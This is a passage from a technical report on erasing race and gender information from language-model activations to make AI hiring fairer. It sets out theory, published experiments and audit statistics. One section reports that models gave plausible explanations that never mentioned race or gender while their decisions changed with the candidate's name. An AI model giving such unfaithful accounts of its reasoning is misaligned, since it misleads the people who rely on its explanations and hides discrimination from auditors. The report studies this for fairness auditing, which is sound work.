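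LEACE is the edit that makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the group means and m is the overall mean.

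In the earlier toy example, suppose the groups are the same size, with means (5, 4) and (1, 4), so d = (4, 0) and m = (3, 4). Suppose also that the first entry has variance 8, the second has variance 4, and their covariance is 2. The formula then replaces the first entry with 3 + (x₂ − 4)/2, where x₂ is the second entry.

| Activation | After affine concept editing | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
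| (5, 6) | (3, 6) | (4, 6) |
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |

LEACE keeps the part of the first entry that the second entry predicts, so its average squared change is 7 instead of 8. The smaller change does less damage to the model's performance on other tasks, but the guarantee about the attribute is the same.

Erasing race and gender separately can leave their combinations predictable. Suppose the mean along some direction is +1 for Black women and White men, and −1 for Black men and White women. If the four groups are the same size, the mean for each race and each gender is 0. LEACE would change nothing, but a linear predictor could still tell Black women from Black men. Engineers can prevent this by erasing a single attribute that has each combination as a value.

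Even if the engineers fitted the edit to real applicants, the means will differ slightly by chance among new applicants, and by more if those applicants come from a different pool.

### A group that linear erasure cannot hide

Suppose one entry of the activation, z, is +1 or −1 with equal probability for people in group 0, and always 0 for people in group 1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the activations already meet the definition of linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing.

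The next layer of a neural network can still identify the group perfectly. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) gives |z|, the absolute value of z:

| z | ReLU(z) | ReLU(−z) | Sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This takes two units and one addition. Most current language models use smoother relatives of ReLU, which can do much the same.

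The guarantee can fail even without a second layer. A rule that selects everyone with z above 0.5 uses only a linear score and a cut-off, yet it selects half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because equal means only give the groups equal *average* scores, while an employer that interviews everyone above a cut-off needs equal numbers above it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell's theorem about yes/no decisions therefore has to assume more than equal means.

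### The guarantee that would be enough

To limit what any later layer could do with the activations, one has to compare their whole distributions. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the edited activations in the two groups. Any yes/no decision that depends only on the activation corresponds to a set A of activations that lead to Yes, so the groups' selection rates are P₀(A) and P₁(A). The total variation distance is the largest difference that any set can produce:

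TV = max over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|.

The gap in selection rates for any decision is therefore at most TV, however many nonlinear layers follow the edit. The limit still holds if the model makes random choices, because its selection rates are then averages over such sets.

The same distance determines how well anyone could guess the group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of group 0 and the share of group 1 that a predictor identifies correctly. For a predictor that guesses group 1 whenever the activation falls in a set B, it is

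½[P₁(B) + 1 − P₀(B)] = ½[1 + P₁(B) − P₀(B)].

The best choice of B makes this (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0, nobody can beat 50%. In the example with z, TV is 1 and |z| identifies everyone correctly.

An employer promising a gap of at most 5 percentage points for every possible decision would have to show that no predictor of any kind can exceed a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. The requirement is stricter for impact ratios when few people are selected. With a distance of 0.05, an employer that interviews 40% of one group will interview at least 35% of the other, which gives a ratio of at least 0.875. If it interviews 10% of one group, it could interview 5% of the other, which gives a ratio of 0.5. To guarantee a ratio of at least four-fifths, an employer must show that the distance is at most a fifth of the higher selection rate. If that rate is 10%, the distance can be at most 0.02 and the best possible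 balanced accuracy at most 51%.

### Why a probe cannot supply the guarantee

A probe is only one way of guessing the group, so its accuracy sets a lower limit on the distance. A balanced accuracy of 56% on new data means the distance is at least 0.12, apart from sampling error. At 50%, the probe shows only that the distance is at least 0, which is true of any distance. An upper limit would require a bound on the accuracy of every possible predictor, including those nobody has trained.

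This problem also arises in practice. In one of their own experiments, Akbari and colleagues found that neural-network probes scored at chance after a single round of erasure, while a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, reached about 80% accuracy on the same activations. When they simplified the activations with a further processing step, the neural-network probes did about as well as the SVM. They concluded that the information had still been in the activations after erasure, and that the probes had missed it because they were hard to train. With groups of equal size, 80% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.6.

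Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, with toxicity as the attribute. After they applied one steering method, a new probe recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then undid the edit with its exact inverse and trained another probe, which reached 84.9%. The steered activations must have contained at least that much information about toxicity, since the inverse had no other input.

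The choice of score can also hide information. Most erasure papers report plain accuracy and compare it with the share of people in the larger group. Suppose there are 600 people in group 0 and 400 in group 1, and the activation has only two possible values:

| Activation | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 400 | 400 |
| b | 200 | 0 |

The best possible plain accuracy is 60%, the same as guessing group 0 for everyone. But selecting everyone with activation a would include all of group 1 and only two-thirds of group 0, a gap of 33 points. The best balanced accuracy is 67%, which reveals the problem, so an assessor should ask for that figure.

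He and colleagues instead use AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. AUROC doesn't depend on group sizes either. But an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove erasure, since the raw score z in the ±1 example gets exactly 0.5.

### What the distance leaves out

Even a distance of zero would not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are qualified, and the activations have the same distribution in both groups. Any rule based only on the activations then selects both groups at the same rate, say 30 of each. If the rule selects as many qualified people as it can, it selects 30 of the 40 qualified men, all 20 qualified women and 10 unqualified women. It therefore selects 75% of the qualified men and 100% of the qualified women.

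He and colleagues prove that linear erasure involves a similar conflict. Let q be the mean activation of qualified people and u that of unqualified people, and suppose that men and women have the same mean within each category. With the numbers above, the men's overall mean is 0.4q + 0.6u and the women's is 0.2q + 0.8u, so they differ by 0.2(q − u). Erasing gender across the whole pool makes this difference zero, which requires q = u. A linear predictor could then no longer predict who is qualified. Whenever the attribute correlates with qualification, erasing it across the whole pool therefore either removes the linear signal of qualification or leaves the attribute linearly readable among people in the same category.

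He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found that information of this second kind remained in all four image models. They propose a variant that makes the means equal within each category. This variant is closer to what an employer needs if it aims to treat qualified men and women equally. But it requires labels of who is qualified, and in hiring these would often come from past human decisions, which may be biased.

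Equal distributions also allow a name to decide individual outcomes, as long as the changes in each direction balance out.

The distance is also specific to one population and one set of prompts, so a new job advertisement or a different applicant pool can change it.

The most serious limitation for language models is that later layers can use attention to recover the attribute from word positions the edit did not change. Simai and colleagues report that this partly undoes an edit made at an earlier layer, so in their text-generation experiments they edit the last layer's output. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

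Editing every layer and position helps, but it does not extend the theorem to the whole model. Suppose the activations at two word positions are each +1 or −1 at random. In group 0 they are always equal, and in group 1 they are always opposite. Neither position alone contains any information about the group, so the distance between the groups is zero at each. But a layer that reads both can multiply them and get +1 for group 0 and −1 for group 1. The bound on decisions applies only if "the activation" means everything that the later layers can read, taken together.

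### Certified fair representations

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara and colleagues) examines how properties of a representation place an upper limit on the unfairness of any decisions later based on it. FARE (Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) makes such limits practical by using a decision tree to sort people into a small number of cells and showing the decision-maker only each person's cell.

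The advantage is that a small number of cells allows only a small number of decision rules. Suppose there are four cells and an auditor draws 1,000 people from each group:

| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 240 |
| 2 | 250 | 260 |
| 3 | 240 | 250 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 |

The total variation distance in this sample is half the sum of the differences, or 0.02. Because there are only 16 possible yes/no rules, the auditor can allow for sampling error in all of them at once. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a population distance of at most about 0.095, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 people per group in the same proportions, the limit would be about 0.044. The calculation assumes that the engineers fixed the cells before the auditor drew the sample, and that the sample represents the people the system will be used on.

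A language model's activations are vectors of thousands of numbers that vary almost continuously, so there is no short list of rules to check. Without an assumption about how smooth the distributions are, a finite sample cannot give a useful upper limit, because two samples that look alike could still come from distributions that never overlap.

An employer's final decision has only two outcomes, Yes and No, so an employer that uses one fixed model for one purpose can measure its selection rates directly. It will usually learn more from those rates than from any theorem about activations. Guarantees about representations are more useful to a developer that publishes a model or its embeddings without knowing how others will use them.

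### Current nonlinear methods

Newer methods try to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their means. They reduce an estimate of the difference between the distributions on a finite sample, so none of them proves an upper limit on that difference for people outside the sample.

#### Density matching

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a method that looks for a projection that makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. It measures similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' averages on a very large set of nonlinear features. With the features used here, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method assumes that information about the attribute lies in a flat subspace that a projection can delete. Engineers choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more.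 The method works better when applied after LEACE.

A common benchmark for erasure is *Bias in Bios*, a set of about 400,000 online biographies labeled by gender and by 28 professions. Before erasure, a probe could predict gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with 99.4% accuracy. Applying LEACE first and keeping 50 dimensions reduced this to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% that guessing achieves, but it also reduced accuracy at predicting profession from 80.0% to 54.1%. When 150 dimensions were kept, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession.

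The erased activations still contain information about gender, even though the gender probe's accuracy was only 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained a classifier to predict profession from these activations, and added up the absolute differences between men and women in how often it predicted each profession. With 50 dimensions, the sum was 0.29. Half of this, 0.145, is the total variation distance between the men's and women's predicted professions, so the distance between their erased activations must be at least as large. A rule that selected everyone whose predicted profession was one predicted more often for men would select men at a rate 14.5 percentage points higher than women. The probe's result didn't reveal this difference, partly because plain accuracy can stay near the baseline while the groups still differ.

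#### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared strengths of all relationships in which a smooth function of the activation varies together with a function of the attribute. Under suitable conditions, it is zero only if the activation and the attribute are independent.

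The method alternates between two steps:

1. Engineers train a small neural network to transform the activations. The training reduces their dependence on the attribute and preserves their dependence on the original activations and, if labels are available, on the task.
2. They then solve an equation for functions of the result that carry as much of the useful information as possible and have zero covariance with the attribute. The outputs of these functions become the input to the next round.

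The rounds continue until probes score close to chance. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from ten probe runs, seven with SVMs and three with neural networks. On their three benchmarks with BERT, probes still predicted the attribute at 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods, and at about chance after Obliviator.

The method assumes that any dependence is smooth enough for HSIC to detect and that the sample represents the population. It also reduces task accuracy more when the attribute correlates with the task. In one test, the task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the attribute was race, labeled using dialect as a proxy. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, erasing race until probes predicted it with 55% accuracy reduced task accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American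 English, the same degree of erasure reduced it from 72.4% to 57.8%. An employer whose applicants differ by group in education or experience should expect something closer to the second result. The loss of accuracy also varies between language models.

The fairness figures again suggest that some information remained. On the biographies with BERT, the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted each profession fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. If this is a plain average over the 28 professions, the gaps add up to about 0.41, which implies a distance of at least 0.2. A distance that large is hard to reconcile with complete erasure, unless the fairness figures come from an earlier round than the probe results.

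#### Reconstruction with independence

Simai and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder turns the activation into a shorter code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the person's attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and dependence between the code and the attribute, which is again measured by HSIC.

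They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute, then the code keeps everything except the attribute. Because the theorem assumes independence, it cannot show that the attribute is gone, only that nothing else has been lost. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false in hiring if, for example, women have more career breaks. In simulations where they broke this second assumption, probes still did not find the attribute, but the code lost more of the information that overlapped with it.

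On the biographies with BERT, their method keeps much more of the useful information than Obliviator does:

| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

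The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues, and the first row uses a different set of probes, so the comparison is approximate.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, by checking whether the measured dependence was larger than it was with randomly shuffled attribute labels. On a set of tweets with equal numbers in each racial group, the test detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, so an auditor who tested only 1,000 would have missed it. On the same task, a neural-network probe predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple method based on the most similar examples reached 57.3%. With groups of equal size, this implies a distance of about 0.15, enough for a 15-point gap in selection rates. In their ethics statement, they write that concept erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

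## Measuring whether the edit makes decisions fairer

The theorems about erasure don't cover a language model's final decision, so an employer that wants to know whether an edit made its hiring fairer has to count the model's decisions. The closest published example is the résumé experiment by Karvonen and Marks. A filing is likely to copy its design. The paper's detailed tables qualify the headline result in ways that matter to an assessor.

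### The résumé experiment

Karvonen and Marks edited four open-weight models: Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (27 billion), and two versions of Gemma-3 (12 billion and 27 billion). They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of Claude without editing them.

They used names and pronouns to signal race and gender on the 111 information-technology résumés. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. To make the context realistic, they added a company's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and text about its culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

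The table gives the matched-pair gaps in the Meta runs, in percentage points. The first four columns are averages over the four instructions, and a positive number means the gap favours Black or female candidates. The last column gives the size of the largest gap in either direction under any single instruction.

| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after | Largest single gap after |
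|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 |

The edit worked best where the bias was largest. It also worked in the General Motors runs with the top-10% instruction, where every average gap ended at about 1 point or less.

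Karvonen and Marks summarise the gaps after the edit as typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages of signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral's race gaps under the four instructions were −3.2, 0.9, −1.8 and 1.8, which average to −0.6 although their average size is 1.9. The edit increased women's advantage from 3.6 to 5.4 points in Gemma-3 12B when the model was instructed to check for hidden assumptions. An employer will normally use one instruction, so an assessor should ask for the gap under that instruction.

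Karvonen and Marks also ran a test in which they removed the names and added a line about membership of a college alumni group. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by about 7.6 points. After it, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by about 1.0 and 2.2 points respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige, but argue that race caused at least part of the original gap, because directions computed from names in unrelated scenarios removed most of it. That argument is reasonable, though a race direction could also contain some information about colleges.

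Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In runs where GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained their answers, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's demographic signal changed, and found none there either. On one résumé, Claude recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, giving plausible reasons both times.

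### What the edit cost

Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They also compared acceptance rates before and after the edit:

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
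| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The paper attributes the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. This roughly fits Mistral, which accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates before the edit and about 33% of both afterwards. But Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% and 59% before the edit and 67% of both afterwards. If the edit had only removed a preference, the final rate should have been near the two earlier ones, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. In the General Motors runs, where the prompt asked for the top 10%, the same model's acceptance rate rose from 59% to 74%.

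Leniency can hide bias, because a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. If a preference shifts the log-odds of a Yes by a small fixed amount, the gap between groups is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate. For Gemma-3 12B, p(1 − p) is 11% lower after the edit, falling from 0.249 to 0.221, so leniency explains very little of the fall in its race gap from 10.3 points to 0.2.

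The same formula explains part of the bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added company details. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with bare prompts and 40% with the Meta text, which roughly doubled p(1 − p). But its race gap grew almost sixfold, so most of the increase must have another cause.

The experiment covers only two races and two genders, résumés from one field, and one stage of hiring, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The edited runs used only open-weight models. They all included an instruction against bias, so an employer that applies the edit without one is relying on an untested setup.

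### Whether the edit makes the group means equal

The toy version of affine concept editing left out one step that Karvonen and Marks take. After subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, they divide each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, and only then rescale the vector to length one to get the direction u. They also edit race and gender together, so each activation v becomes

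v′ = v − Σ(v·u_d − b_d)u_d,

where the sum covers the race and gender directions and b_d is the midpoint between the groups along each.

The division, a form of whitening, reduced the damage to MMLU scores on the Gemma-3 models. However, the linear guarantee requires u to point along d, the difference between the group means, and after the division it generally doesn't. After an edit along a single direction u, the remaining difference between the means is d − (d·u)u, which is zero only if u and d are parallel.

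Suppose d = (4, 2), and the two entries have standard deviations of 4 and 1. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (1, 2), so u = (1, 2)/√5. The edit removes (1.6, 3.2) from the difference and leaves (2.4, −1.2), which is 60% as long as d. A linear probe could still use the remaining difference.

Editing the race and gender directions at once can cause another mismatch if they overlap, because correcting one shifts the component along the other. Suppose their dot product is 0.2 and an activation's gender component is 3 above its midpoint. After the edit, its race component is 0.6 below the race midpoint instead of on it.

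So the published formula does not equalise the group means exactly, even on the scenarios used to compute it. The measured gaps are still evidence in their own right, but an employer that uses this version cannot also claim guaranteed linear erasure. Karvonen and Marks have released their code, and an assessor with the edited model can check whether the means are equal by computing both after the edit.

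### Converting a gap into an impact ratio

At low selection rates, even a small gap produces a low impact ratio. If the favoured group's selection rate is s and the gap is g, the ratio is 1 − g/s. For a gap of 2.5 points:

| Favoured group's rate | Other group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 17.5% | 0.88 |
| 12.5% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.75 |

A gap that looks negligible at a 40% selection rate therefore fails the four-fifths benchmark at 10%. This example is hypothetical, because the edited models never selected so few people, even when the prompt asked for the top 10%, and their gap might shrink if they did.

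The edited models do well at the acceptance rates Karvonen and Marks report. Their lowest ratio is 0.87, from Mistral with the Meta text and the legal reminder, where it accepted 26.6% of men and 30.6% of women. Before the edit, Mistral's lowest ratio was 0.67, for White compared with Black candidates under the same instruction. When acceptance rates are low, a small gap can produce a low ratio. With the top-10% instruction and one of the four warnings against bias, GPT-4o, which they did not edit, accepted 6.3% of White and 12.6% of Black candidates, a gap of only 6.3 points but a ratio of 0.50.

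These ratios compare copies of the same résumés, so they are not the impact ratios that a bias audit requires.

### Why steering made differences larger in FairGap

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the résumé experiment. The paper introduces FairGap, a benchmark for language models that recommend books, films and games. Each test uses two prompts that list the same things a user liked but differ in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". The model recommends ten titles for each prompt.

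FairGap has one measure for the recommendations and one for the activations. The output measure compares the two ranked lists. For each depth from 1 to 10, it takes the proportion of titles that the two lists share down to that rank, then averages these proportions with more weight on the top ranks. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the output difference. The formula as printed gives 0.35 for two identical lists, but Lu and colleagues report averages as low as 0.07, so they presumably rescaled it. If identical lists score 0, swapping only the first two titles gives 0.15.

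The internal measure is the cosine distance between the two activations at the last word position of the prompt, averaged over four depths in the model. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way.

Lu and colleagues then removed the gender direction at the five layers where it separated the groups most. They did not use the affine edit, and they removed the direction only while the model was processing the prompt.

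| Model and domain | Internal difference, before | After | Output difference, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 | 0.00194 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 | 0.00092 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.00014 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The internal difference fell by a factor of up to 8, but the output difference grew in all three conditions. The paper's table lists six conditions, but the results for three are estimates, so the measured evidence covers one attribute and two models from the same family.

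Differences between the tasks could explain part of the conflict. A candidate well above or below the cut-off gets the same Yes or No after a small disturbance. A list of ten titles can change in many more ways, and each title the model writes affects the ones that follow. The studies also measure outcomes differently. FairGap counts any divergence between the lists, whereas a matched-pair gap is a net figure, in which differences in opposite directions cancel out. The résumé study's tables do not report how many decisions changed, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

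The edits also differed in ways that could matter. Lu and colleagues set the component to zero, which Karvonen and Marks found badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. They also left most layers unedited, so the model could still read the user's gender there while writing its list. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the removal destabilised the recommendations, but they report neither the quality of the steered recommendations nor a comparison with a random direction. Without one of these, we can't tell whether the effect came from removing gender specifically or would have followed any disturbance of the same size.

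Cosine distance is also a poor measure of how much an attribute can influence an output. The activations (5, 4) and (1, 4) from the earlier example have a cosine distance of 0.20. Adding a third entry of 100 to both reduces the distance to 0.0008, but a later layer that uses only the first entry still receives 5 for one and 1 for the other, so the attribute can influence the output as much as before. The distance also depends heavily on the word positions at which it is measured. For gender in Llama-8B, Lu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.0398 at the words that state the user's gender, 0.0070 at the end of the prompt, and 0.00005 when they averaged the activations over the whole prompt.

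The fall in internal difference is also unsurprising, since the edit removed the direction along which the two sets of activations differed on average. It confirms that the code worked, just as a chance-level probe score does on the data used for an erasure.

*Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) suggests another way an edit can backfire. The experiment zeroed the weights of individual neurons that responded differently to two demographic groups. It ranked neurons by the size of the difference and ignored its sign, so the selection mixed neurons that pushed towards a stereotype with neurons that pushed against it. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, bias sometimes fell and sometimes rose, depending on which kind dominated. General ability barely changed, with one model retaining 99.5% of it on average, so a good score on a test like MMLU does not show that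 an edit reduced bias.

FairGap is good evidence against accepting a smaller internal difference in place of an outcome test, though it does not refute the résumé result. The two studies used different edits, tasks and models. Applying both edits to both tasks, with a random-direction control, would show which of these differences matters most.

### Effects on attributes that nobody edited

Removing a gender preference can change the gap in selection rates between other groups, such as older and younger applicants, even if the edit affects nothing else. Suppose a model raises women's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points and lowers older applicants' chance by 3. If 80% of the older applicants and 50% of the younger ones are women, the older group's selection rate rises by 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 points and the younger group's by 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the rates are equal if the groups are otherwise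 alike. After a perfect gender edit, the older group's rate is 3 points lower than the younger group's. A matched-pair test on age would have found the age preference before the edit, but the impact ratio for age worsens only afterwards.

An edit can also affect another attribute directly if the directions for the two attributes overlap. Experiments on this have had conflicting results. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models. Two of the methods remove a bias direction from the activations of the last few layers. Reducing one kind of bias frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. They used StereoSet, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an anti-stereotyped one. Their test had only 78 examples in the religion category, which gives a single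 score a margin of error of about 11 points, so small changes in that category mean little.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to give unbiased answers about gender, which changes the weights rather than the activations. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. Overall, scores improved for most attributes, but all three models got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Scores also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

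Spillover can also be beneficial. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing for gender and race also improved scores for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. The models were BERT, ALBERT and TinyBERT, which are much smaller and older than the ones employers now use.

None of these experiments measured selection decisions, so they don't establish whether a race or gender edit will harm older or disabled applicants in a particular hiring system. They show that editing for one attribute can reduce or increase bias on others. An employer should therefore test the edit's effect on the other attributes the law protects, at least those it can signal on a résumé.

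### A test procedure for the employer's edit

The employer should finalize the edit, the prompts and the largest acceptable gap before running the final test, so that its engineers cannot adjust them to suit the results.

The test should use the exact prompts the employer will use, with its real job descriptions and selection rate. If several departments write their own prompts, the employer should test a sample of them and report the largest gap as well as the average. Results from one template may not carry over to another.

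*Signals of group membership.* If the engineers computed the direction from names, the test should include names they did not use and other signals, such as pronouns, colleges, clubs and addresses. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The method adds a correction only when a classifier detects a biased answer in the activations, and the researchers built both from BBQ questions. With Llama-3 8B, the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 13.6 to 1.5. On CrowS-Pairs, a separate test where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, the score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. The two benchmarks measure different things, but anyone relying on the BBQ result alone would have been far too optimistic about the method.

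*Baselines.* A comparison between the edited model and the original does not show what caused the improvement. The employer should run the same cases in several versions:

| Version | What a comparison with the full system shows |
|---|---|
| No edit and no instruction against bias | The combined effect of both measures |
| Instruction only | What the edit adds |
| Edit only | Whether the edit depends on the instruction |
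| Instruction plus a random direction | Whether any equally large disturbance would have closed the gap |

The random version may hardly change the model if engineers set the component along the random direction to its average, because activations may vary very little along that direction. Engineers should instead measure how far the real edit moves each activation and move it the same distance along the random direction. They should repeat this with several random directions, since any one of them could happen to be helpful or harmful.

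Separate tests for race and gender can miss a gap that affects only Black women, for example, so the employer should report the rate for each combination of race and gender. Karvonen and Marks report only the separate results.

To test whether the edited model still judges résumés well, engineers can remove a required qualification from some résumés and check that the model rejects more of them than it did with the qualification included. This is a more direct test than MMLU, which doesn't measure how well a model judges résumés. The employer could also compare the model's choices with those of experienced recruiters, although recruiters may have biases of their own. If the edit changes the overall acceptance rate, engineers can rank candidates by how much more likely the model is to answer Yes than No, then select the same number with and without the edit. This separates the edit's effect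 on fairness from its effect on leniency.

The employer should also run both versions of the model on the same past applicants and compare the impact ratios, if the law allows it to use the necessary data.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an auditor compares two separate groups of applicants, each with a selection rate of about 30%. With n people per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

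1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n).

For a margin of 2 points, n = (1.96/0.02)² × 0.42, or about 4,000 people per group.

Matched pairs need fewer because most résumés get the same decision with either name, so differences between candidates mostly cancel out. Let D be the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, and g the gap. The margin for n pairs is

1.96 × √((D − g²) / n).

When the gap is small, g² is negligible and only D matters. If the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, as they are for separate people, they would differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and the formula would give the same 4,000. In practice they differ much less often:

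| Share of pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 42% | about 4,000 |
| 10% | about 960 |
| 5% | about 480 |

At 10%, the auditor needs about 1,900 decisions in total instead of 8,000. A small pilot test can provide a first estimate of D.

Most of the open-weight rates in the résumé study are consistent with 222 pairs for each instruction. If decisions differed within 10% of those pairs, the margin of error for one instruction would be about 4.2 points. The 5.4-point gender gap in Gemma-3 12B would slightly exceed that margin. However, with many combinations of model, instruction and attribute, a few such results would be expected by chance.

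Averaging over the four instructions reduces the margin of error, but probably by less than Karvonen and Marks assume. They calculated it as if the four runs were independent, although all four used the same résumés. If the errors in any two runs had a correlation of 0.5, the true margin would be about 1.6 times the published one. An employer can avoid understating the margin by treating each résumé, with all its versions and prompts, as one unit in the calculation.

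The employer should show that the whole 95% interval for the gap is within the limit it set in advance. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the gap is small, because a test with few cases will rarely find anything significant. With a limit of 2.5 points and a margin of error of 2, an observed gap of 0.4 would pass because the interval runs from −1.6 to 2.4, but an observed gap of 1 would fail because the interval extends to 3.

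Low selection rates require narrower margins. If one group's rate is 10%, a 2-point gap is enough to lower the ratio to 0.80, so a 2-point margin is too wide to be useful. For a 1-point margin, with decisions differing in 4% of pairs, the employer needs about 1,540 pairs for each comparison, including those between combinations of race and gender.

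## Testing for bias that remains inside a model with fair outputs

Suppose the employer's edited model passes its output tests. The matched-pair gap is small, the whole interval lies within the limit the employer set, and no combination of race and gender does noticeably worse. A critic then trains a new probe on the edited activations, and the probe can still predict applicants' race. The employer has to explain why this is harmless or concede that it is a problem.

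The answer depends on what the model does with the information:

- Race is *encoded* if some predictor can recover it from the activations.
- It is *usable* if changing that information inside the model changes decisions.
- It is *used* if the differences that real résumés produce in that information change decisions.

A probe tests only whether a model encodes information about a group. Researchers test whether that information can affect decisions by steering the model's activations towards one group and counting the decisions that change. The steering is only a test, and nobody proposes leaving it on while the system screens real people.

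### The mortgage experiment

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* is a preliminary draft by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it. They created 1,500 fictional mortgage applications that varied in credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. Each application had one version with a White-associated name and one with a Black-associated name. They asked Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny each version.

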